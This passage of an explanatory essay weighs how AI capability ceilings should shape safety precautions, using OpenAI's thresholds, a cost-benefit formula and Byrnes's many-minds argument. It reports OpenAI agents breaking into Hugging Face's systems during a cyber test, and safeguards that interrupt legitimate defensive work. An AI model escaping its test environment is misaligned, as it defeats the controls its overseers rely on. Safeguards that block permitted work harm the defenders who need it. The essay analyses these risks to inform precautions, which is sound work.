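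The computer scientist Dan Weld similarly told Conn that he agreed with the Asilomar principle but feared it would distract people from nearer problems, such as job losses and terrorists who use AI. Another near-term problem arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical. It responded with fairly ordinary measures, such as better isolating its test environments from the internet. Someone preoccupied with an all-powerful AI might have dismissed these measures as pointless.

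Assuming unlimited power also makes it harder to plan for very capable AI. If an AI can talk its way past any guard and break any lock, there is no reason to choose one lock over another. People who design defences have to assume there are some things the attacker can't do. The safest assumptions come from physics and mathematics, and they should be narrow. For example, physics rules out trying every 256-bit key, but not stealing the key.

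### Threats that need no ceiling

Some arguments about dangerous AI don't depend on how far a machine could surpass human abilities. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines an AI that can do what ten trillion unusually smart people could do if they worked together and thought 100 times as fast as we do. In one year, it could do as much thinking as everyone alive today could do in 125,000 years. None of these minds would need an ability that humans lack, so such an AI could be overwhelmingly powerful even if humans were at the limit of forecasting and persuasion.

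Shah and colleagues also argue that just automating what humans can do, and running it at much greater scale and speed, could achieve things that humans can't.

Such arguments use human achievements as a lower bound, but they also assume that machines can match those achievements and that there is enough computing power to run all the copies. If each mind used 20 watts at human speed, as a brain does, and power use rose in proportion to speed, Byrnes's ten trillion minds would need about 1,000 times as much power as humanity uses today. A million minds at ten times human speed would need only about 200 megawatts at the same efficiency, which is within the range of a large data centre. They could do ten million person-years of thinking in a year, but they would still have to wait for experiments and might share the same blind spots. Anyone who cites them as an example of a threat also has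 to explain why they would do harm, or why someone would use them to do it.

OpenAI's thresholds mostly don't require superhuman skill either. A model reaches one of them if it speeds up research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. In cybersecurity, skilled people have been finding unknown flaws in browsers for decades. A model that can do the same is dangerous largely because many more people could use it to find such flaws, and far more often.

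### What each mistake costs

Suppose that without a certain precaution there is a probability *p* of a harm that would cost *H*. If the precaution would reduce that probability by a fraction *r*, it is worth its cost *C* when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A delay that costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $200 billion harm is worthwhile if the probability of that harm without the delay, *p*, is above 0.5 per cent. If the delay would reduce the risk by only a tenth, *p* has to be above 5 per cent. In either case, a developer can't justify skipping the delay just by saying that the model probably can't cause the harm.

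An assumed ceiling that is too low can also be hard to notice. A developer who is sure that a model can't do something has no reason to test for it, so the first sign of the mistake may be an attack. If the ceiling is too high for a particular model, further tests may reveal the mistake. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a finding on Astra in only 25 days. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, OpenAI could have relaxed the precautions.

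Those precautions delayed training and added to computing costs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Some of this was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so not all of it resulted from being unable to rule out the Critical level.

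OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. This could do more harm than the delay. If defenders can't use the model to find and fix flaws, attackers with another model may find them first. So people who overestimate an AI's abilities won't necessarily be "in great shape", as Yampolskiy hoped they would be.

The formula breaks down if people treat the possible harm as infinite, because even the tiniest probability then justifies any precaution, including safeguards against an AI that stops storms with poems. OpenAI avoids this by fully tracking only abilities it can measure and that have an identifiable path to severe harm. But a filter like this can leave out something important. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, saying its risks didn't fit the criteria. The following year, an AI was more persuasive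 than champion debaters. Most of the persuasive effect faded within months, so OpenAI may still have been right. It continues to study persuasion, but a model that became dangerously good at it would not trigger the framework's safeguards.
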